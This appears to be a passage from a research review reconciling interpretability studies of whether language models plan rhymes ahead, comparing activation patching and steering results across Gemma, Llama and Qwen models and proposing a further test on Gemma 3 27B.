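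Jacopin's result agrees with the other studies. Ma and Rui found that patching the newline in small models had almost no effect, and Maar and colleagues found that steering there had little effect. Jacopin presents his result as a limit on how far Anthropic's finding extends, and says it is not evidence about Claude.

### Which disagreements are real

Another apparent conflict comes from where the studies intervened and how they measured success. In April, Jacopin reported that six methods that don't steer with rhyme features, including activation patching and steering with average differences, had failed to redirect rhymes in Gemma 2 2B. Maar and colleagues succeeded with average differences in every model they tested. However, Jacopin intervened just before the rhyme and counted a success only if one particular word became the model's first choice, while Maar and colleagues intervened at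 the end of the first line and accepted any word with the right sound. Jacopin has since limited his claim to the methods he tested.

The choice of features probably matters too. Jacopin's injections had no effect at the last word of the first line, where Maar and colleagues could always change the rhyme. His features push the model to write a given word, whereas their average over many lines with the same rhyme captures how the last words sound. The model needs to store that sound at the end of the first line.

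Jacopin also tried to replicate the steering of Maar and colleagues on three models. Steering cut the rate of rhyming from 60% to 30% in Llama 3.2 3B but raised it in Gemma 2 2B. He points out that the raw steering vector is far longer in some models than in others, so multiplying it by 1.5 in every model may not steer them all equally strongly. He steered at one fixed depth and measured how often the models still rhymed, so his results don't contradict the finding that steering can replace one rhyme with another.

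Two disagreements remain once these differences are set aside. First, the two tests of backward planning give different answers on whether models such as Qwen-3 14B write the middle of a line to suit its rhyme. Second, the studies disagree on how planning depends on model size. Maar and colleagues see it from 1B upwards, while Hanna and Ameisen find reliable planning only at 14B, and then only for short phrases such as an article and its noun. Part of this disagreement again comes from definitions, since the evidence from small models comes largely from changing the end of the first line. But Maar and colleagues also report above-chance regeneration in their smallest models. Someone would have to repeat that measurement with lines of fixed length to learn whether those models prepare their rhymes or just stop at a convenient word.

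Gemma 3 27B is the best candidate for a fuller test of whether the newline holds a particular planned word or only a sound. Researchers could block the second line from attending to the first line's last word, then steer the model at the newline from one word toward another with the same rhyme and subject. If the model planned a particular word, steering should change the ending and make the earlier words in the second line fit the new ending better. It should do neither if the newline holds only a sound.
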